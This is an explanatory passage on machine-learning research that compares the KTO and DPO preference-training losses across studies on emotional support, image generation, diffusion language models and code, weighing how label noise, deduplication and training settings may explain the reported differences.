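Converting pairs into binary labels can itself clean the data. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) trained several methods on pairs of replies to people seeking emotional support. For KTO, it split the pairs and removed duplicates, so a reply chosen over three others appears in three of DPO's training pairs but only once in KTO's data, as a desirable example. The team used DPO's general training settings for every method and adjusted only the settings specific to each. The paper reports that all the methods worked and that some beat DPO, but any difference between KTO and DPO could come from removing duplicates, the shared settings or the loss.

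The effect can be stronger in image generation. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* adapted KTO to Stable Diffusion, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The training data were image pairs from Pick-a-Pic. An image counted as desirable if anyone had ever preferred it and as undesirable otherwise, which gave 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable images.

This rule labels an image desirable if it wins any comparison, which removes every contradiction about an image before training begins. An image with one win and four losses gets a single desirable label, whereas ordinary splitting would give it one desirable label and four undesirable ones. KTO's vanishing gradient therefore can't be credited with handling these contradictions. The rule also favours images that appear in many comparisons. An image with a 30% chance of winning each comparison has a 30%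 chance of being labelled desirable after one comparison and an 83% chance after five.

The KTO-trained image model beat the released DPO-trained one, both with users and on all five automatic scorers. Its win rates ranged from 51.6% and 53.2% on two scorers to 74.2% and 78.4% on two others. Because the opponent was an existing model, this is a comparison of two complete training recipes. The sigmoid was again the best of the value functions tested, which agrees with the language-model result, but neither experiment measured label noise.

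*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model that writes text by filling in masked words across a whole passage instead of writing from left to right. Such models can't easily calculate the probability of a complete answer, so the method uses an estimated lower bound. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's, with ties split equally.

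| Test set | KTO version | LLaDA-1.5, trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| kto-mix-14k | 65.9% | 57.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.3% | 60.3% |

Jindal and colleagues say this comparison is not like for like. The KTO models were trained on data from the same collections as the test prompts, while LLaDA-1.5 was trained with a DPO-style loss on about 350,000 pairs from elsewhere. That overlap could easily account for a two-point lead on UltraFeedback.

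The reference point mattered here too. The team replaced KTO's usual estimate with the average implied reward of the labelled responses in the same batch, and compared this with using no reference point. At the main setting, the one used for kto-mix-14k, the average raised the win rate from 60.6% to 65.9%, which is more than half of KTO's 8.7-point lead over LLaDA-1.5. The gains at two other settings were 7.3 and 9.3 points. The average also makes KTO a little more like a pairwise method, because it measures each response against others in its batch, although these usually answer different prompts.

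### Labels from program tests

Computer programs allow a more direct check of the noise explanation, because running them against tests gives a pass/fail result that can't create a preference cycle and doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) further trained four instruction-tuned models. For each programming problem, they sampled eight solutions from the model and kept at most one that passed the dataset's tests and one that failed. KTO used the results as good and bad labels, and DPO used pairs of a passing and a failing program.

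The averages below cover seven programming benchmarks with equal weight. Several of the benchmarks overlap, so the averages are useful mainly as a summary.

| Model | Before | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 40.8% | 41.2% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.1% | 51.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 49.6% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.7% | 54.1% | 54.5% |

KTO scored higher than DPO in 12 of the 28 results, DPO scored higher in 8, and they tied in 8. On average, KTO led by less than 0.2 points. Its largest lead was 2.4 points, for the 3B model on HumanEval, which is about four of that benchmark's 164 problems. DPO's largest lead was 2.1 points, for the 1.5B model on an extended version of the MBPP benchmark.

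This negligible lead is consistent with the noise explanation, which predicts one when the labels are mostly right, but neither method changed the models enough to leave much room for a difference. DPO raised the averages by 0.4 to 0.7 points and KTO by 0 to 1.4. The mathematics shows that the two losses push a model in nearly the same direction until it has moved some way from its starting point.

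HumanEval is the one benchmark that also appears in the Zephyr experiment. KTO beat DPO on it by 0.8 points with UltraFeedback's AI-written judgments, and by about 0.8 on average across the four models with program tests. Both differences are too small to mean much, but they are a reason not to credit cleaner labels for the difference between KTO's large GSM8K lead and its small code leads. The models, training data and skills are different too.

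KTO and DPO were also trained under different conditions. KTO's learning rate was twice DPO's, and only KTO could use problems whose sampled programs all passed or all failed. Nechnech and colleagues ran KTO on the 3B model with three random seeds but report only one DPO run. KTO's average over the three runs was 1.8 points higher than DPO's score on HumanEval and slightly lower on the two hardest benchmarks. For DeepSeek, training KTO on programs written by a different model lowered one benchmark score by 1.5 points, more than any difference between KTO and DPO on DeepSeek.

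Program tests don't eliminate label errors either. In each of the three main training sets, between about 1,200 and 1,400 programs passed the dataset's tests even though at least one of their functions failed a test of its own. One solution to a scheduling problem left out a condition and gave answers that were too low on some inputs that the dataset's tests didn't include. Such a conflict doesn't always make the whole program wrong, but incomplete tests create errors in one direction, by marking faulty programs as good.

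Another experiment in the same paper did change the quality of the labels. Nechnech and colleagues' own method adds a KTO-style loss for each function in a program, normally with labels from automatically generated tests. They replaced these labels with verdicts from GPT-5.4 mini and trained the 3B model again. On a large sample of functions, GPT-5.4 mini had agreed with the tests on 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones. Pass rates fell by about a quarter on BigCodeBench Hard and an eighth on LiveCodeBench. On BigCodeBench Hard, the model did worse than with ordinary KTO, which uses no function labels.

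KTO's average push is proportional to $2w-1$, where $w$ is the share of good labels, and this helps explain the damage. If the network treats all correct functions alike, the judge's verdicts give them a $w$ of 0.522, so their upward push shrinks to 4% of its full strength. Faulty functions have a $w$ of 0.059 and keep 88% of their downward push. The bounded loss offers little protection because wrong labels make up almost half of the labels on correct functions, too many to be outliers.

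Pairwise training could have worked better with this judge. Suppose a developer pairs a correct and a faulty version of each function and keeps the pair only if the judge passes one and fails the other. If the judge's errors are independent, she would keep about 49% of pairs in the right order (0.522 × 0.941) and 3% in the wrong order (0.478 × 0.059). About 95% of the remaining pairs would be correct, though she would discard nearly half of the original ones. Comparing the two versions cancels out much of the judge's excess strictness, while KTO trains on all of its mistaken "fail" labels. Nechnech and colleagues didn't train DPO on the judge's verdicts, so this advantage is a prediction.
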